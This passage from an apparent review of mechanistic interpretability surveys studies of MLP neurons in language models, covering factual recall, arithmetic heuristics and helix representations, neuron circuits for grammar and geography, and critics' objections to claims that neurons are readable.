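At ten words for each of 286,000 neurons, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take nearly three million words. That is a serious problem for explaining the whole layer, but less of one for explaining why a model chose one answer over another, because most of those neurons probably have little to do with that choice. The count also does not directly measure whether each neuron has one meaning, which is what Cammarata's 90% concerns.

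The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations were on only a few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent to them. If a router sends mostly medical text to one expert, nearly all of that expert's neurons will seem to be about medicine. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were sorted.

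This does not yet undermine the results of Tigges and colleagues, because inneratom-ai has not run the check on the model they used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token. inneratom-ai invites Goodfire to respond and promises a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

### Objections to the essay and the paper

The best-known sceptics commented in October, before the companion paper came out. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution.

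The companion paper tests whether descriptions predict what neurons do, which weakens the charge that the claims are a hunch, but it does not answer Hilton's objection. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, which could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Researchers can know that a neuron responds to Colorado without knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Hilton's organisation, ARC, uses a far stricter standard in its own work, and by that standard a network with 432 parameters is still unexplained.

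According to IBTimes UK, Nanda complained that the word "readable" was being stretched too far. His complaint also applies to the newer results. A person can recognise the theme of a pole with one main function, several related ones and a tail of weak activations, but whether that makes it readable enough depends on what the person wants to predict.

A later objection concerns the text researchers use to test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted to reverse engineer models to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work on familiar documents may fail in those situations. The post proposes testing whether we learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than from reading the prompt.

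It also lists kinds of text that would make the test harder. Some contain patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated puzzle world. Others are gibberish or contain "glitch tokens", which can make a model behave strangely. The list also includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and documents that developers emphasise in training, such as a description of the model's intended character.

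These cases matter for the 95% detection result because random passages from a large corpus will include few of them. The fine-tuned models that Shone and Dunlap audited are closer to what testingthewaters wants, because researchers had trained unusual behaviours into them. But the auditors searched for neurons that had changed, and did not have to predict behaviour from existing descriptions. A stricter test would write the descriptions from ordinary text, keep them unchanged while running the model on jailbreaks and glitch tokens, and measure how much of the 73% recovery in the simulation test remains.

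## Tracing particular behaviours through the MLPs of language models

To find out how a model's neurons work together to answer a question, researchers choose a narrow task and follow the computation from the prompt to the answer. They have traced factual recall and arithmetic most closely, and have recently found small neuron circuits for grammar and geography. Each study explains only some steps of the computation.

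### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), an early account of what MLP layers do, compares them to a memory. It calls a neuron's read vector a key and its write vector a value. The formula for the layer is the same sum over neurons as before, but the paper hypothesises that the key matches some pattern in the text and the value promotes tokens that are likely to come next. For example, a neuron whose key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a" might promote "while".

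To test the keys, Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 passages that activated it most strongly and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. In the first nine layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In later layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The test was lenient, and this average is at least as consistent with polysemantic neurons as with memories that each have one clear key.

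The results for the values were weaker. The researchers multiplied each write vector by the model's output matrix to find the token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. It almost never did in the first ten layers, and the rate rose to only 3.5% in later ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the values clearly carry information about the next token, but few neurons work like a simple entry in a lookup table.

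Neurons also act in large groups. A typical passage activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. This can easily happen because the neurons' contributions are added together. If one neuron adds 3 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", and another adds 3 to "horse" and 2 to "dog", then "dog" has the highest total, with 4.

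The key-value picture is therefore useful for describing neurons, and later studies of facts and arithmetic rely on it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to treat the write vectors as ready-made features, and finds them nearly as interpretable as the features sparse autoencoders learn. But the key-value picture does not explain how a model performs any particular task.

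### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The team expected the facts to be stored in superposition, because a model benefits from storing as many facts as it can and never has to recall facts about two different athletes at the same token.

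The team first used ablations to narrow the problem. For a two-token name, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the last name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the two names into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The other layers hardly mattered for looking up the sport, so the team only had to explain how five MLP layers turn the sum of two token vectors into one of three sports. Those five layers still contain about 50,000 neurons.

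The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise a full name and write the sport directly. The team tested this by looking at each neuron's input before the nonlinear function. If the stream holds only a first-name vector plus a last-name vector, each name adds a fixed amount to that input. Suppose "Michael" adds 2, "Keith" 1, "Jordan" 3 and "Smith" 0.5. The inputs for Michael Jordan and Keith Smith are then 5 and 1.5, and those for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan are 2.5 and 4, so both pairs add up to 6.5. If Michael Jordan's input is too high for the sums to match, some earlier neuron must already have combined the two names. The team found this in the neurons that contributed most directly to the sport, so the layers must compute something between the separate names and the sport.

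Another hypothesis was that the first few layers give every full name its own arbitrary vector, which later layers use to look up the athlete's sport. An arbitrary vector holds no information about sport, so a classifier trained on some athletes should predict the sport of others no better than chance until the lookup. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily through layers 2 to 4, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The team thought a looser version might contain some truth, but found it very hard to prove or disprove.

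The team gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. It thinks the task itself may be the problem, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett plays baseball. There is therefore no general rule whose steps the neurons could represent. Training only has to find weights that fit the table of facts, and many tangled sets of weights could do that. The team also trained networks with one or two MLP layers to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked.

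They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table for names and studying how later layers use the results. They doubted that sparse autoencoders, which describe only a layer's output, would have helped.

The study therefore shows where the model looks up which of three sports an athlete plays, for athletes whose sport it can recall, but not how the lookup works. It also doesn't prove that the neurons are uninterpretable. The team pointed out that 1,500 facts are few for studying 50,000 neurons. A neuron that responds to a trait that hardly varies among the athletes, such as nationality or era, would have looked like noise.

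### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap returned to factual recall in November 2026, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By switching neurons off, they found that the model recalls a fact through several paths. A fact therefore usually depends on many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts.

Removing neurons one at a time can hide their importance when several support the same answer in parallel. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score of "basketball", which beats the next-best answer by 3. Removing any one leaves "basketball" ahead by 1, so each seems unnecessary, but removing two puts it behind by 1 and the model answers wrongly.

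The two studies examined different halves of the problem, so this result need not contradict the pessimism of 2023. Suppose a neuron writes "basketball" to the residual stream for 40 players. Shone and Dunlap would count it as interpretable because they can tell from its write vector what it writes. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know how the neuron distinguishes those players from other people who share a first or last name with them, which depends on its read vector and on all the earlier layers. The newer finding explains what information the neurons supply, but not how they supply it for the right person.

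A direct comparison would use the same model and the same athletes for both questions. Researchers could describe the neurons based on their outputs, then use those descriptions to predict which invented names, such as "Larry Jordan", would also activate them. Accurate predictions would show that the descriptions capture part of the lookup as well as its result.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

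Arithmetic, unlike trivia, follows rules, so meaningful intermediate steps could help a model solve it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for these steps in four ordinary language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each whole number was a single token, and kept only the problems that the model solved correctly.

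To find the important parts, they ran the model on one problem but replaced the activation of a single layer or attention head with its activation from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A part matters if this swap makes the first problem's answer less likely or the second's more likely. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. A classifier could predict the answer from the residual stream starting at about layer 16, but not earlier.

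About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to solve the problems. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Many followed simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and pushes the model's output towards numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two identical inputs. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

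It takes several rules to identify the answer. The table shows how three neurons could find the answer to 226 − 68 if each added 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule. The first rule belongs to the real neuron in layer 24, and the other two are made up for illustration.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
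| 158 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The modular addition networks narrow down their answers in much the same way.

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 most important neurons and compared the problems that activated each one with the problems that the rules would predict. They found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. When they ablated the neurons for one rule, the model got worse at the problems that rule applies to.

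They also report that their circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This measure divides the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token, then rescales the result so that a fully ablated model gets 0. It is therefore not the share of problems the circuit gets right. On a single problem, anything below 1 means that a wrong answer scored highest, so an average of 0.96 could come from a few bad mistakes or many narrow ones. Because the full model solved all the problems used, we can learn little from the figure about why models get sums wrong.

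A larger gap is that a rule such as "fires when the result is between 150 and 180" describes when a neuron fires but not how. The neuron can fire this way only if its input already reflects the difference between the two numbers. A rough range is easy to compute, since a read vector can add the size of the first number and subtract the size of the second. The last digit is harder because it goes up and down as the numbers grow, so no linear function of their sizes can match it.

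### Adding 36 and 59

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models store a number as a point on a helix, which records the number's size along one direction and its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it represents the last digit. The model can then add numbers by adding angles, as the modular addition networks do. For example, to find the last digit of 36 + 59, we can let each increase of 1 be a tenth of a turn, or 36°. The 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.

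Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2025, traced this same sum through an attribution graph, in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. The graph splits into two paths. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which promotes sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which promotes sums that end in 5.

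Neither path determines the answer by itself. If "near 92" means 88 to 96, the first path leaves nine candidates, and the second leaves only numbers ending in 5. Only 95 fits both. The model does not seem to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as children learn to do, although its explanation described that method when the researchers asked how it had done the sum.

The feature for 6 plus 9 also fires on text with no written sum, for instance when the model works out the year of a journal issue from its volume number. It therefore seems to be a general part of the model's arithmetic rather than specific to one kind of prompt.

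This is one of the clearest accounts of a computation in a commercial language model, but it explains the steps between features, not how the MLP layers compute each feature. The transcoder has a single unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The real MLP layers might use one neuron for this, or hundreds of neurons that respond to periodic functions of the numbers.

### Whether the accounts of arithmetic conflict

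The three accounts can largely describe the same computation at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave that depends on the sum s and repeats every ten numbers:

cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9

The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5 and 0.81 when s ends in 4 or 6, so a ReLU neuron with this input fires only on sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would describe this neuron with a rule about the result, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted waves of this kind to the inputs of individual neurons, would describe it with a wave. A transcoder might learn a feature for sums ending in 5. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same wave would make the neuron fire on sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, which looks like a cruder rule.

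Nikankin and colleagues take a similar view of an earlier study that found waves in models trained on addition. They consider its findings significant, but only part of a more complex mechanism.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model has a general method. Adding angles works equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a set of separately learned rules should fail on pairs that few rules cover, even when similar pairs are easy. To test this, researchers could remove the ten-number circle from the residual stream. If the rules only read off a rotation, neurons that respond to the last digit should stop working, while those that respond to broad ranges should keep working. If the last-digit neurons also keep working, they must get the digit in some other way. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so researchers could run the test on those models.

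### The same sums in symbols, words and code

The same calculation can be easy or hard for a model depending on how it is written. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, solves 21% of a set of multiplication problems when they are written in symbols, 48% when they are written as word problems and 73% when they are written as Python code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for all three formats.

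They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they considered the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. In Llama-3-8B, they then ablated all the other neurons in the later layers. When they selected the shared neurons from about the top 100 to 500 in each layer, the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction, though multiplication and division needed more neurons. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

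In one experiment, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one.

| Operation | Failures on symbols repaired by copying activations |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
| Division, copied from word problems | About 90% |
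| Division, copied from code | Varied, and fell as they copied more neurons |

Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The shared neurons are in the layers that write the answer. If the word problem led the model to 158, copying those neurons' activations also copies the 158. That would repair the output even if the earlier layers handled words and symbols in completely different ways. The result is strong evidence that the formats share a final stage, where the same neurons promote the same numbers.

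The neurons' roles also carry over only partly between formats. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94–100% of the shared neurons matched some rule in every format. But a neuron can match several rules, and averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats (54% for addition and 20% for multiplication). Between any two formats, the lists of rules overlapped by 75% on average. A description of a neuron based on symbols is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to what it does in code.

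The labels also give some evidence about how the model computes the answer. For addition in symbols, rules about the result were more than four times as common as rules about only one of the two numbers. Most of these neurons therefore respond to something that depends on both numbers, but the rules alone do not explain how the model combines them.

### Neuron circuits for grammar and geography

The studies of facts and arithmetic each took a lot of task-specific work. Arora and colleagues built a more general method, which scores how much every MLP neuron contributes to a model's answer. A common way to score a neuron is to multiply its activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. This score can be inaccurate when the function is curved. For example, Swish turns an input of 2 into 1.76, but its slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by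 the slope gives 2.18.

Their method, RelP, replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, here 0.88. The credit is then 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, exactly the output. In a gated neuron, which multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each number half the credit, since otherwise the same output would count twice. It treats attention patterns and rescaling factors as fixed, as attribution graphs do. RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, and the researchers test the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

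Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence templates. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In a harder template, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved almost all of its preference for the right verb. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of that preference.

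Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders. Those comparisons used the MLP's output after W_out, where the axes have no special meaning and circuits need about 100 times as many units. They also used a noisier scoring method, with which neurons still did slightly worse than autoencoder features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

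However, even a small set of neurons can have too many connections for anyone to follow by hand. When the researchers traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. The circuit shows which neurons determine the verb in simple sentences, but because it contains only MLP neurons, it doesn't show how the model uses attention to identify the subject.

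Arora and colleagues also traced a question that Anthropic had studied with transcoders, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons scored highly. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Anthropic had found in a different model:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
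|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen for that group. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 such questions.

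These interventions are good evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and that individual neurons take part in each step, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer. The researchers chose those neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 high-scoring neurons are not in any of the six groups. It is also easier to change an answer by scaling a few neurons than to produce it with those neurons alone. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and hope that better automatic grouping and descriptions will help.
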